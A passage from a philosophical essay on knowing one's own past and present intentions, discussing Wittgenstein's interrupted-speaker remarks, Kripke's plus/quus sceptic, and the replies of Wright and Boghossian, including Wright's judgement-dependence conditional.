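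These remarks damage some investigative models more than others. They describe Anna well, and they count against the view that she deliberates as Katherine did beside her son's crib. Carruthers, however, can agree that Anna neither considers nor judges the earlier situation, because he thinks her mindreading faculty interprets it without her noticing. The tickle is also a poor match for Nichols and Stich's monitor, which copies a decision without any sensation. They would say that the copied state is a decision because of its role in producing action. Wittgenstein's remarks do show that neither process gives Anna grounds she could offer her colleagues, but she could depend on a mechanism without having such grounds.

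### The practice of saying what one was going to do

In §654 Wittgenstein says that we mistakenly look for an explanation where we should treat the facts as "proto-phenomena", or starting points. Here the fact is that people play a certain language-game, his term for a way of using words together with the activities that surround it. They tell one another what they were going to say or do, and others believe them, answer them and hold them to it. In §§655–656 he advises us to regard this practice as primary rather than explain it by the experiences people have when they take part in it. He treats talk of feelings as one way of looking at the practice.

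He then asks how human beings came to report past wishes and intentions. He does not answer, but he has already given a hint in §647, where his example of the natural expression of an intention is a cat stalking a bird. People similarly show their intentions when they draw breath to speak or reach for a door handle. A child whose father stops her on the way to the biscuit tin might learn to say "I was going to have one", and so express an intention she can no longer carry out.

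Wittgenstein has more to say about what such reports are for. In §659 he asks why he would want to tell someone about an intention as well as about what he did. It is not because the intention was one more thing going on at the time. He wants to tell the other person something about himself that goes beyond what happened then. Suppose a man tells his sister that he was going to ring her that evening. She learns very little about the events of his day, but she learns something about where she stands with him. Wittgenstein adds that a person reveals this through a reaction, which one might also call an intuition, and not on the basis of self-observation. (Whether the same holds for the man's reason for ringing is a separate matter, because Wittgenstein distinguishes reasons from causes.)

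In §660 Wittgenstein compares "I was then going to say" with "I could then have gone on", which someone might say after following a calculation that the teacher broke off. The comparison helps because being able to go on is not an event. A girl who knows the alphabet still knows it while she eats lunch, although nothing that happens during lunch amounts to her knowing it.

Wright thinks Wittgenstein puts nothing in place of the picture of inner observation, and he is uncomfortable with this refusal to explain. One reason to share his discomfort is that people often forget what they were going to say, presumably more often after a long interruption than a short one, which raises the question of what they have lost. Wittgenstein could reply that brain research may well discover this, but that the research would explain how people are able to take part in the practice, not what their reports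 mean. He leaves room for such research in §632, where he says that physiology might determine whether a statement of intention causes the action that follows. The reply is fair, but it makes his advice more modest than it first appears, because he has given no reason to reject a causal theory of how Anna remembers.

### The piano tuner and the drawing

From §661 onwards Wittgenstein mostly discusses remembering whom or what one meant. In §666 someone is in pain while a piano tuner works in the next room, and she says "It'll soon stop." It matters whether she means the pain or the tuning. Wittgenstein grants that in many cases her attention will be on the one she means. But in §667 a man who is only pretending to be in pain says it will get better soon, and he means the pain even though he has none to attend to. A mental image would not settle what someone meant either. In §663 Wittgenstein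 compares such an image to an illustration, which makes sense only to someone who knows the story.

Wittgenstein allows introspection some role. In §677, a woman who has been swearing may look inward when someone asks whether she really meant it, and answer that she was half joking. But he holds in §676 that "I meant this by that word" has a different use from a report on the speaker's state of mind. In §§692–693, he says that a teacher explaining a number series means the pupil to write a particular number in the hundredth place, even if the teacher never thought about that place. He compares calling this meaning a mental activity to calling a rise in the price of butter an activity of the butter.

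The most important remarks for Anna's case are §§682–684. Someone asks the woman whether she was thinking of the noise or the pain, and she answers that she was thinking of the piano tuning. Wittgenstein wonders whether she is stating that a connection existed or making one with her answer, and asks, "Can't I say both?" In his next example, he draws a head and says that it is N., although it looks more like M. He again asks whether he has reported a connection or made one. He then considers the case for calling it a report. His words refer to things that were there before he spoke, and they imply that he would have given a particular answer if someone had asked him at the time. He remarks that although this is only a conditional, it is still a statement about the past.

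### Whether the later report makes it so

Child asks three questions about this material. One is how a person's past attitude is related to her present belief about it, and he defends a realist answer. Another is what it means to call her report a "response". He also asks whether her past attitude might depend on her later tendency to ascribe it to herself, and not consist in anything that was true of her at the time. He thinks Wittgenstein gives us no reason to believe this, contrary to some interpretations.

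Calling Anna's report a response could mean that she makes it as she might cry out in pain, without basing it on any grounds. Expressivists build on that comparison. But a cry does not refer to a particular time, whereas Wittgenstein observes, in the fragment on the philosophy of psychology printed after the *Investigations*, that someone who says "I was then going to say" is talking about a particular moment and a particular action. So "response" can describe how Anna comes to make her report without settling what makes it true.

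The Default View that Wright finds in Wittgenstein comes nearest to the interpretation that Child rejects. If its rule of accepting people's avowals also covers avowals about the past, then Anna was going to propose Maria because she is now disposed to say so and nothing overrides it. Wright might not go so far, since he has doubts about extending the near-guarantees for present sensations to the past.

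There is still a good argument for the interpretation. Even if we listed everything that happened before the telephone rang, including Anna's glance, her thought about the overspending and her five words, we could not tell from the list which proposal she was about to make. Adding an inner sentence or a sensation would not help, for the reasons Wittgenstein gives in §641 and §646. Yet her colleagues are right to treat the question as settled when she answers it. If nothing at the time settled it, her answer must have done so. This would also explain why Wittgenstein calls the practice primary and says that the report goes beyond what happened then. The drawing is the best illustration. Its lines look more like M., but they seem to become a picture of N. because the person who drew them says so.

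The weak point is the step from what happened at the time to what was true at the time. Wittgenstein compares "I was going to say" with "I could have gone on", and it can be true that someone could have gone on even if no event at the time amounted to this. Likewise, Anna may have been set on naming Maria even if no event in her mind amounted to being set on it. When Wittgenstein says that her report goes beyond what happened then, he may mean that it is about her and not just about a sequence of events. His conditional in §684 fits this reading well. If someone had asked Anna just before the telephone rang whom she was about to suggest, she would have said "Maria", and this was true whatever she says afterwards.

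The drawing can support the realist too. The man may have been trying to draw N. all along and done it badly. In that case, he would have rubbed out the nose if someone had told him it was M.'s. If he was only doodling and decided at the end to call the face N., then his words do make the connection, but it would be misleading for him to say that he had meant N. from the start. Wittgenstein's willingness to "say both" is harder to interpret. A realist can suggest that Anna's answer reports an old link and also makes a new one, since she now stands behind the proposal and her colleagues can ask her to defend it. On this reading, her answer adds something to her intention but isn't what makes it true that she had it.

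### When the reports conflict

In these remarks, Wittgenstein does not discuss someone who sincerely gives two incompatible reports. Suppose Anna says on Monday, straight after the call, that she was going to propose Maria. By Friday she has forgotten this answer, and when a colleague asks again, she says just as confidently that she was going to propose Tom. The reports are incompatible because her sentence had room for only one name.

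If Anna's later inclination makes the report true, we have to say which inclination counts. Both can count only if what she was going to say on Monday depends on the day someone asks. If the latest one counts, then on Friday it became true that she had been about to name Tom, and her colleagues were mistaken all week through no fault of their own. The earliest one seems a better choice because the meeting was still fresh in her mind, but that matters only if there was something for her to remember that she could later forget.

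A defender of the interpretation could say that neither report counts on its own, and that the practice of reporting intentions includes ways of dealing with conflicts. Her colleagues would look at what else she did on Monday. They might find that she had brought a copy of Maria's timetable to the meeting, or recall that she had complained about Tom that morning, and they would then discount Friday's answer. This position is much better, and close to the Default View, which allows others to override an avowal. But the timetable was in her bag before the telephone rang, and the colleagues treat it as a sign of what she already had in mind, just as a realist would expect.

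Realism also has a difficulty. It may be impossible to find out which report is true, and the conditional in §684 will not always help. Anna may have been undecided between Maria and Tom, and if a colleague had asked her for a name before the telephone rang, the question might have made her choose. She would then have given a definite answer although she had had no definite intention. A realist can accept that, if she was undecided, there was no fact about which of them she was going to propose. It doesn't follow that her later reports decide the matter, since it was her state on Monday that left it open.

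### Queen Victoria's last thoughts

The biographer Lytton Strachey wrote that as Queen Victoria lay dying, she may have thought of her mother's youth, of her own, and of Prince Albert in his uniform. Wittgenstein returned to this passage several times in his lectures and notes on psychology. Child points out in *Queen Victoria's Dying Thoughts* that we understand Strachey's guess, even though the queen may have been unable to tell anyone what she was thinking. In that case she would have had no disposition to report her thoughts, so on a theory that makes thoughts depend on later reports, Strachey's guess would be neither right nor wrong.

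According to Child, Wittgenstein holds that we learn the words "she thought" in cases where people say what they thought, write it in a diary or act on it. Only then can we understand the idea of someone thinking something without admitting it, which Wittgenstein calls an "exception-concept". One could instead explain an unspoken thought by what the person would have said if she had been able and willing to speak. Child sees three ways to develop Wittgenstein's account.

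On a realist reading, we apply the same concept to the dying queen that we learned from people who talk. Child compares this with colour. We learn what "red" means from things we can see to be red, and we then understand the claim that something is red in a place where nobody could survive to look at it. Such a thing is red if it is the same colour as the red things we have seen. Wittgenstein might object that we have not yet said what "the same colour" means when nobody can look. Child thinks Wittgenstein would be right that the concept depends on a human practice of sorting things by colour, but sees no obvious reason why a concept developed in this way should not apply beyond what people can observe.

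Talk about the queen's last thoughts may instead be closer to fiction. People enjoy telling such stories, and on this view a story is correct only in the sense that others find it fitting. Someone who thinks that reports constitute thoughts would naturally fall back on this view, because it explains our interest in Strachey's guess without supposing that there was a fact for him to guess. Alternatively, Strachey's sentence may have a meaning because someone could check it in principle, for instance by finding a trace of the experience in the queen's brain. Wittgenstein mentions such a trace in one of his notes, and says that it does not matter if the idea seems far-fetched.

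Child finds it unclear which of these Wittgenstein would have accepted. Wittgenstein keeps asking what we can do with a sentence about the queen's thoughts, which suggests to Child that he saw its use as an extension of the concept, perhaps as when people call one day of the week fat and another lean. Child thinks this would be a mistake about thinking, and that Wittgenstein should have resisted the view if it tempted him. If the queen had rallied for a minute and said that she had been thinking about her dogs, Strachey would have been wrong. On the fiction view, he avoids being wrong simply because she died without speaking, which is hard to believe.

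Suppose Anna had fainted when the telephone rang and had woken with no memory of the meeting. She would never have been inclined to report what she was going to say. If such an inclination is what makes it true that she was going to propose Maria, then she was not going to propose anyone, even though she was halfway through the sentence. Her case is easier for a realist than the queen's, because Anna was already talking and her colleagues would have heard the name if the telephone had not rung, while the queen may have been unable to speak by the time the images came to her.

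## Kripke's sceptic about past meaning and Wright's reply

A realist about Anna's intention says that something was true of her before the telephone rang, even if no event in her mind amounted to the intention. The American philosopher Saul Kripke described a sceptic who would deny this. The sceptic's argument appears in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and Kripke said he found it in Wittgenstein's *Investigations*. He compared himself to an attorney presenting a case and did not claim to believe the argument. Most early commentators, including Wright, thought it wasn't Wittgenstein's either. If the argument works, nobody has ever meant anything by a word, and it extends easily to what people intend.

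### Plus and quus

Someone asks Jones for the sum of 68 and 57, and he says 125. Kripke supposes that Jones has never done this sum before and has only added numbers smaller than 57. This is unlikely, but Jones has done only finitely many sums, so the example could instead use a number larger than any he has added.

The sceptic tells Jones that he should have said 5. Jones naturally replies that when he used "+" in the past, he intended "68 + 57" to stand for 125. But he can't have intended this by thinking about 68 and 57, because he had never considered them together. He must mean that he intended to go on applying the same function as before, and the sceptic asks which function that was. Perhaps it was one that Kripke calls "quus":

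x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and they agree on every other sum Jones has done. They differ for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 but quus gives 5 because neither number is smaller than 57. If Jones answers 125, he keeps to his earlier intention if he meant plus all along, but departs from it without noticing if he meant quus.

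The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct as arithmetic because 68 and 57 add up to 125, which the sceptic accepts. It is correct as a use of the sign "+" only if Jones meant addition by that sign, and the sceptic doubts that he did. The doubt does not concern the steps Jones took to reach his answer, such as carrying the one, which are what a pupil or a language model describes when asked to show the working.

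The sceptic lets Jones recall everything he has ever done and everything that has ever passed through his mind, and asks him to find a fact that makes it true that he meant plus. The fact must also show why 125 is the answer Jones ought to give, not merely the one he does give. If Jones can't find such a fact even with a perfect memory, the sceptic concludes that it doesn't exist.

### What Jones can offer

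Jones's past answers don't show whether he meant plus or quus, because they fit both. He might remember telling himself, for example, to count out one heap of marbles, then another, then the two together. The sceptic replies that Jones had also used the word "count" only finitely many times, so he may have meant something by it that agrees with counting for small heaps but not for large ones.

Jones could say instead that if anyone had asked him yesterday, he would have answered 125. On this suggestion, what he meant consists in his dispositions to respond to various questions. Kripke objects that these dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before he had taken them in. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, defines a function called "skaddition", which gives the sum for numbers Jones can handle and 5 for all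 others. Jones's dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition.

One can try to repair this by asking what Jones would say if he lived long enough and had a large enough memory. But Miller points out that a long-lived Jones would give the sum only if he meant addition. If he used "+" to mean multiplication, he would say that 68 + 57 is 3,876. So the ideal conditions have to include his meaning addition, which is the fact we were trying to explain. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and these count as mistakes only because of what people mean by "+".

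The suggestion resembles Wittgenstein's conditional about the interrupted speaker, that Anna would have said "Maria" if someone had asked her. The objection about very large numbers doesn't apply here, because she needed only one name, but the objection about mistakes does. She might have been about to blurt out "Marta", her sister's name, while intending to propose Maria. A realist should therefore treat the conditional as good evidence of what Anna intended, and not as what her intention consisted in.

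Wright agrees with Kripke about dispositions, though he thinks the matter is subtle. He thinks understanding a word is more like an ability to make one's use of it fit a constraint, and someone with that ability can still make mistakes. Other philosophers have tried to defend dispositional accounts of meaning. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen describes an essay by Henry Jackman, who argues that Kripke was wrong to tie each word to its own set of dispositions. If meaning depends on the whole pattern of a speaker's dispositions, some of them can be dispositions to make mistakes.

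Jones might finally say that meaning plus has a special feel, as a headache does, and that he remembers feeling it. Kripke answers much as Wittgenstein did about the tickle that might accompany every intention. A feeling could not determine how Jones should answer sums he has never considered. Even if a particular feeling always came with meaning plus, Jones would have to remember that it went with plus and not with quus, so he would already need to know what he had meant.

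Kripke then extends the conclusion to the present. Tomorrow Jones will remember everything about today, and if he still can't show what he meant today, then nothing about today determines what he meant. Kripke's sceptic accepts that there are no facts about meaning but keeps the practice of saying what people mean, which we may do when their use of a word agrees with ours. Wright doubts that anyone can deny only the facts about meaning. Whether a statement is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, it is hard to see how there can be facts about which statements, including the sceptic's own, are true.

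### Wright's reply

Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, starts with the claim that past behaviour fits too many hypotheses. No finite evidence proves a general hypothesis, yet we think it reasonable to expect that green things will still be green next year rather than blue. Explaining why this is reasonable is Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. If the riddle has a solution, Jones may be able to say that plus explains his past answers better than quus does.

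Kripke anticipated this, and replied that it makes no sense to call one hypothesis more probable than another unless there is a fact for them to be about. Wright objects that the sceptic can't use the claim that there is no such fact to rule out Jones's reply, because he is entitled to that claim only once his argument has succeeded.

But Wright is not satisfied with the reply, because it misdescribes how Jones knows what he meant. An archaeologist who dug up clay tablets covered with sums would have to work out which function best explained them, but Jones doesn't study his old exercise books to find out which function he meant. James Shaw, whose essay Verheggen also describes, holds that Jones meant addition partly because addition is the most regular way of continuing from his past answers. Regularity would then be part of what makes it true that Jones meant addition, and not just evidence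 for it. But this still wouldn't explain how Jones knows which function he meant without looking back at his past answers.

Wright therefore turns to the point where the sceptic rejected the instruction about the marbles. Jones remembered a thought, but the sceptic would not let him assume he knew what he had meant by it. In effect, the sceptic allows Jones to know what he meant only if he can derive it from something else.

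Wright applies the same rule to "Yesterday I saw it raining." Because the speaker's knowledge of what she saw is in question, she may not say that she remembers seeing rain. She may cite only what she now seems to remember, what other people say, the damp ground and the weather records. All of this evidence could be the same even if she had seen no rain. By the sceptic's reasoning, there is then no fact about what she saw yesterday. The same argument will apply tomorrow to what she sees today, so it also implies that there is no fact about what she sees now and that nobody knows anything by perception.

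Nobody should accept that, so the rule must be flawed. Wright concludes that the rule is fair only where knowledge has to be inferred. If Jones can know what he means by "+" at the time without inferring it, he can later answer the sceptic by remembering what he meant. He might misremember, just as the other speaker might misremember the rain.

The comparison shows that the sceptic can't win just by refusing to let Jones rely on his memory. But the sceptic also asks what kind of state it could be to mean plus, which is less clear to us than what it is to see rain. Kripke considers the answer that it is a unique kind of state, neither a feeling nor a disposition. He objects that this is mysterious, because a state of a finite mind would somehow have to cover every possible sum. He may not have been fully convinced by this objection. Reinikainen (2024), in *Kripke against Kripkenstein*, points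 to a later passage where Kripke admits that this "primitive" view "often sounds rather good to me".

Wright answers that ordinary intentions have the features Kripke finds mysterious. Suppose a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on her land. Her intention covers an unlimited number of people and situations, and she need not have thought about any of them. This is no more puzzling than the fact that "All whales are mammals" applies to whales that nobody has seen.

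She also normally knows her intention without inferring it. People do many practised things, such as locking up at night, without thinking about them, yet if asked beforehand, they would have said at once what they were going to do. Wright argues that even when thoughts accompany an intention, she doesn't learn what she intends by reflecting on them, because she would first need to know which thoughts to reflect on. If "I'll take them to court" goes through her mind, she can recognize it as her intention, and not a daydream, because she already knows what she intends.

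This is the reverse of what Lawlor says about Katherine, who starts with the words "have another" and works out what she wants. Carruthers could still say that an unconscious process selects and interprets the thought before the landowner is aware of having to choose. But Wright needs only the ordinary notion of intention, on which the landowner has nothing to work out.

Jones can now say that he remembers intending to use "+" for addition. The sceptic will ask what he meant by "addition", and could ask the same about any words Jones used to answer. Wright replies that Jones accepts the description of his intention because he knows what he intended. Jones did not learn his intention from the description, so a strange interpretation of its words doesn't threaten his knowledge.

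A sceptic could fairly complain that Wright has described this knowledge without explaining it. Wright says that the ordinary notion of intention has problems and might be incoherent. He claims only that the sceptic's argument has no force against it. That is enough to answer the sceptic, who set out to show that no fact about Jones could constitute what he meant.

### How one knows an intention that covers so much

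If the reply works, it is less puzzling how Jones could have meant plus, but we still need to explain how he knows it with authority. Wright ends his paper with this problem. People can decide to play bridge without running through the rules, or suddenly remember how a tune goes without hearing it through in their heads. Wright calls it a mythology to think that all the rules or notes must somehow be present at that moment for introspection to find. He reads Wittgenstein's remark about a teacher meaning a pupil to write a number the teacher has never thought of as a warning against this mythology. A good account of intention has to avoid it and still explain how people know their intentions without inference. Wright thinks this difficulty runs through the last part of the *Investigations*, including the remarks on interrupted speakers.

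Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, agrees that the problem is real. Intentions usually have no distinctive feel by which we could identify them. When someone says he wants to play chess, we take his word for it, although he isn't thinking about all the rules. If he then shows that he doesn't understand them, we withdraw that judgment. So he has authority about what he wants, even though it depends partly on abilities he wasn't thinking about.

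Nichols and Stich's monitor could copy the representation "play chess" accurately, but that wouldn't ensure Doron knows what chess is. Wright suggests that people's judgements partly determine what they intend, an idea Boghossian thinks is worth pursuing but unlikely to succeed. The problem is still open four decades after Kripke's book. In the collection Verheggen introduces, Miller follows Wright in holding that anyone who treats meaning as irreducible must explain both how speakers know what they mean and why their later conduct counts for or against it.

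### Following a rule blindly

Boghossian accepts that intentions can answer Kripke's specific challenge, provided that thoughts don't get their content from rule-following. Kripke seems to assume that people think in an inner language whose symbols get their meanings because people follow rules for using them. If following a rule also takes an intention, nobody could follow rules or have intentions, because each would require the other. Boghossian denies that we follow rules for such symbols, since ordinary people have no access to the symbols and don't know whether they exist. If thoughts get their content in some other way, Jones can intend to use "+" for addition.

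He nevertheless thinks that following a rule cannot ultimately consist in having an intention. His example is a policy of answering every email as soon as it arrives. To follow this rule, he must have it as his reason for replying. If a malicious scientist programmed his brain to make him reply like a zombie, he would do what the rule requires without following it.

Suppose he intends to answer every email immediately, and one arrives. He has to notice that he has just received an email and conclude that he should answer it. This is an inference, and he thinks that inferring is itself following a rule, roughly that from "If C, do A" and "C" one should conclude "Do A". If following that rule also consists in having an intention, he needs a further inference to apply it, and another rule for that inference, and so on without end, so he would never answer the email.

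So people must follow some rules without having a state of mind that spells out what the rules require. Boghossian finds this idea in §219 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein says that he obeys the rule blindly. Boghossian doesn't think dispositions can explain blind rule-following. He thinks Kripke's objections to them are sound, and he adds another. Someone who accepts a rule of inference is disposed to draw certain conclusions because he accepts it. Nothing explains itself, so accepting the rule can't be the same as having the disposition. Moving the inference into unconscious processes in the brain doesn't help either, because if those processes use a representation of the rule, they need an inference to apply it.

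Boghossian can't simply give up on rules, because his own argument is deductive, and he thinks deduction requires general reasons for moving from premises to conclusions. He suggests that a general rule can be someone's reason for a particular step without any inference in between, though he isn't sure this makes sense.

Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, treats Boghossian's problem as separate from Kripke's. Kripke's sceptic asks which rule someone was following, whereas Boghossian asks how anyone gets from a rule to what it requires in a particular case. A chess player who knows the rule for castling still has to look at the board and conclude that she may castle now. Wright accepts that the regress is real but finds Boghossian's suggestion "too difficult", because he can't see how the player could apply a general rule to one case after another without something like inference. He would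 rather deny that every inference follows a rule. A rational person would then just take some steps without following a rule, though Wright admits it is hard to say what makes those steps rational.

Wright's proposal seems better, since it allows that people apply their intentions by inference, as they appear to do. On either proposal, Jones can know that he intended to use "+" for addition, and the man with the email policy can say with authority what his policy is. But if someone asks the man how he got from the policy to answering this email, he may have no further intention to report.

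## Wright's claim that judgements partly determine intentions

Wright's answer to Kripke's sceptic left open how Jones can know, without inference, an intention that covers sums he has never thought about. From the late 1980s, Wright explored the idea that Jones's own judgement about what he intends helps to determine his intention, rather than being a discovery of it.

Some facts seem to depend on what people think. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, & self-knowledge* (2004), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, gives as examples what is fashionable, humorous or nauseating. A hat is fashionable if the right people all consider it fashionable, but they could all be wrong about its weight. Wright needs a way to tell whether intentions are more like fashion or weight in this respect.

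### Tracking and determining

Wright takes the contrast from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Euthyphro thinks acts are pious because the gods love them, so the gods' judgement determines which acts are pious. Socrates thinks the gods love the acts because they are pious, so their judgement tracks a fact that doesn't depend on it. They can't settle the matter by examining more acts, because both expect the pious acts and the loved acts to be the same.

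The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how Wright applies the contrast to colour and shape. Suppose someone with normal eyesight looks carefully at a tomato in good light, for which Wright suggests being outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. She will judge that it is red if and only if it is red. Wright thinks judgements made in these conditions determine the tomato's colour, because in such conditions there is nothing more to being red than looking red to people like her. She can still be wrong about colours under a street lamp, and a colour-blind person can be wrong even in good light.

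Wright argues that visual judgements of shape, by contrast, track shapes and do not determine them. To judge whether something is pear-shaped, someone has to look at it from several sides, and we have to assume that it keeps its shape while they walk round it. It must therefore have a shape before they judge what shape it is. Several people could avoid this difficulty by looking from different sides at once, but Wright thinks there is a deeper one. People also establish shapes by measuring, and a careful measurement overrides how a thing looks. We know from experience, and not just from understanding the word "square", that looking and measuring usually give the same result for squares.

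### Wright's conditional

For intentions, Wright states the match between judgement and fact as a conditional:

C → (S intends to φ ↔ S judges that she intends to φ)

Here S is a person, φ is an action, "→" means "if … then" and "↔" means "if and only if". The formula means that, under conditions C, a person intends to do something if and only if she judges that she intends to do it. C requires her to have the concepts she needs for the judgement, attend to the question of what she intends, and not deceive herself.

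Wright's conditional begins with C, which avoids a problem that the philosopher Mark Johnston raised for a different kind of formula. A formula of that kind would say that a person intends to φ if and only if she would judge that she did under conditions C. For example, a red chameleon might be sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. If we turned on the light so that someone could judge its colour, it would turn green and she would judge that it was green. A formula of the same kind for colour would therefore imply that the chameleon is not red in the dark. A conditional like Wright's avoids this because it applies only once the light is on.

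Intentions can behave like the chameleon. If Anna is undecided, asking her whom she intends to propose may lead her to choose Maria. The rejected formula would imply that she already intended to propose Maria before she chose.

But Wright's conditional also leaves out many intentions. It doesn't apply to a cat stalking a bird, since the cat presumably has no concept of intention, or to a driver who changes gear while thinking about something else. So Wright claims only that judgements partly determine what people intend. A critic may ask why Jones's intentions should depend on his judgements if the cat's do not.

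Wright explains in *Replies Part II* that he uses "constitutive" to mean that what a person takes to be true about her own mind constrains which statements about it are true. He treats this constraint as a basic feature of our concepts, not as the result of her having a better view than other people. The word can make his view sound stranger than it is, but he says he never meant that a toothache has a judgement as one of its parts.

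### Four tests

The conditional could be true even if people merely track their intentions very well. Wright therefore sets four tests that it must pass before we can conclude that judgements determine intentions. The University of Notre Dame notes list only two because they combine two of his tests into one and discuss another separately, as a question about what best explains the result.

Wright's a priori test requires that anyone who understands the concept can know the conditional by reflection, without evidence. The conditional for shape fails this test because we need experience to know that looks and measurements agree.

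His substantiality test rules out a description of C that amounts to "whatever it takes to be right". For example, if nothing prevents Anna from counting the coins in a jar correctly, there are forty if and only if she judges that there are. But this doesn't give her any influence over the number of coins.

The independence test requires that C not assume facts of the kind that the judgements are supposed to determine. For judgements about shape, C would fail the test if it required the object to keep its shape. Wright thinks moral judgements fail too, because someone suited to judge whether a remark was insensitive must already have the right moral principles.

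The conditional passes the extremal test if there is no better explanation of why it passes the other three tests. Wright's example of a failure is pain. Anyone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, but Wright thinks this is because people are directly and infallibly aware of their pains.

This last test matters most in the dispute with investigative models. A reliable monitor like the one Nichols and Stich describe would explain why people are usually right about their intentions. But we would have to discover that people have such a monitor, whereas Wright thinks we are entitled to accept their judgements before learning anything about their brains. Someone who shares Armstrong's view could reply that everyone has plenty of experience of other people being right about what they intend. The extremal test helps Wright only if the entitlement doesn't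 rest on this experience.

### Jones means to resign

On Monday, Jones asks himself whether he intends to resign and judges that he does. He understands the question and is paying attention to it. On Tuesday he turns down a project that begins in the autumn, and on Friday he gives his manager a letter of resignation.

On an investigative model, Jones's judgement was true because it matched a state he was already in. On Wright's account, Jones intended to resign because he attentively judged that he did, and nothing about his conduct gave anyone a reason to set this judgement aside. The judgement didn't have to match any further state, so he had nothing to find out and could answer at once without evidence.

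Barry Smith objects that views of this kind don't really address self-knowledge. Wright replies that Jones's judgement can still be knowledge if knowledge requires only a reliable connection with the truth. Judgements that help determine the facts are reliable, even though the person who makes them isn't keeping track of anything.

Now suppose Jones makes the same judgement, equally sincerely, but never writes the letter. He applies for a promotion, agrees to organize next year's conference, and finds an excuse when a friend offers him another job. He enjoys thinking of himself as about to leave. Wright says people can deceive themselves in this way about intentions that are desirable but hard to carry out, and can also fail to recognize the intentions behind their own actions. He counts cases with a physical cause, such as a drug, as self-deception too, though that is an odd name for them.

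This Jones judges that he intends to resign, but he doesn't intend to. He would be a counterexample to Wright's conditional if C required only concepts and attention. But C also requires that he not be deceiving himself, so the conditional doesn't apply to him.

Wright uses "self-deception" for any motivated condition that might make people mistaken or ignorant about their intentions. Adding "Jones is not self-deceived" to C therefore rules out the errors that would make the conditional false. The conditional is then true for the same uninteresting reason as the one about the coins, and fails the substantiality test. We could instead list particular causes of error, such as vanity or fear of disappointing one's family, but the list would have no end. Or we could try to define self-deception without mentioning mistakes about intention, but Wright doesn't attempt this.

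### Presuming that people are not deceiving themselves

Wright instead removes self-deception from C and lets us presume that Jones is not deceiving himself unless we have definite evidence that he is. In *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, Hossein Khani quotes Wright's reason, that the "grammar" of talk about intentions entitles us to presume this. On this view, the presumption is part of how people use the concept of intention, and they don't need a survey of how often people deceive themselves to justify it.

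This leaves Wright with a weaker claim. Without the clause about self-deception, the conditional isn't true of everyone, but he thinks it is reasonable to believe it of any particular person before looking at any evidence about her. He calls the conditional "a priori credible" when it is applied to a single person in this way. Similarly, it is reasonable to expect each ticket in a large lottery to lose, although we know that one will win. The lottery differs in that we know the odds.

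He then asks why it should be credible. If having an intention were completely separate from believing one has it, we might expect to suspend judgement about a stranger's intentions until we had some evidence of her reliability. Wright answers that our attentive judgements about our own intentions determine those intentions unless something defeats the judgements. When a person's view of himself is coherent and fits his behaviour, "there is nothing else that makes it true that the intention is indeed possessed".

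Wright says we can stop trusting someone about addresses altogether, but not about her own hopes and intentions. This is his answer to the possible objection that we also believe strangers about where they live, though nobody's address depends on what she judges it to be.

A person's later conduct can defeat their judgement about what they intend, as it did for the colleague who offered to take the minutes. But someone can have a real intention and still fail to act on it once, so to reject Jones's judgement, his colleagues need a pattern of behaviour that makes better sense if he never intended to leave.

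Akeel Bilgrami and Annalisa Coliva offer a way to keep Jones's judgement true even if he is deceiving himself. They treat an intention of this sort as a commitment, which a person can have and fail to live up to. Jones would then be committed to resigning but disposed to stay, and his self-deception would lie in this conflict. The account fits someone who reproaches himself every evening for not having written the letter. It is less convincing if Jones never feels he has let himself down, because his alleged commitment then seems to make no difference to him.

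### The Default View

The Default View is easy to confuse with judgement-dependence because both make it proper to accept what people say about their own minds. Under the Default View, we should accept a person's avowals, and we should attribute to her only the attitudes she is willing to avow unless attributing others makes better sense of her. Nothing about the mind explains why we have these rules.

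According to Wright, the Default View starts with language and treats the authority of a person's thoughts about herself as a by-product of the authority that the rules give to her words, whereas judgement-dependence starts with her thoughts. If Jones judges that he intends to resign but tells nobody, his judgement still helps to make it true that he intends to, which explains why people should believe him if he does tell them.

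Wright objects to Wittgenstein's refusal to explain the practice. Wittgenstein thinks we go wrong by treating avowals like reports of observation. If so, it must be legitimate to ask how observers know what they report, and Wittgenstein owes us a reason for not asking the same question about avowals. Any argument that we shouldn't ask it would be a philosophical explanation, which Wittgenstein claims to avoid. Without such an argument, Wright says, the Default View amounts to a "take-it-or-leave-it recommendation".

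Judgement-dependence might supply the missing reason. If a person's judgements about her intentions are too closely connected with the facts to count as tracking them, we shouldn't ask how she tracks them.

John McDowell doubts that there was a problem to begin with. As a 2015 MIT seminar handout presents his challenge, he asks why we should think it impossible to speak with authority but without a basis. He also thinks people must be seduced into philosophy before they find it natural to suppose that other people's minds are hidden from them. Wright replies that the idea of a private inner world is common outside philosophy, citing George Eliot's story *The Lifted Veil*, the belief in life after death, and how easily quite young children grasp the thought that other people might see colours differently.

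These examples show that the picture of inner observation is tempting, but not that there is a real problem. A better reply to McDowell is that we have this authority only about some things. Anna can say without grounds that she intends to propose Maria, but she needs grounds for saying that Maria will accept. We can reasonably ask why the two cases differ, even if we see nothing suspicious about authority without grounds.

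### Judgements about judgements

In 1989 Boghossian argued that judgement-dependence cannot be a general account of what people think, believe and intend. Judgements can determine which hats are fashionable, because people can judge hats before it is settled which ones are fashionable. But a judgement is a state of mind with a content. Before Jones's judgement can determine that he intends to resign, something must make it a judgement about resigning rather than, say, retiring. The account therefore seems to assume facts of the kind it was meant to explain.

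Wright describes the difficulty as a regress. Suppose we ask what makes it true that Jones judges that he intends to resign. If the answer is that he judges that he makes this judgement, we can ask the same question about the second judgement, and so on. If the account stops applying at some level, we need to know what determines Jones's judgements at that level and how he knows about them.

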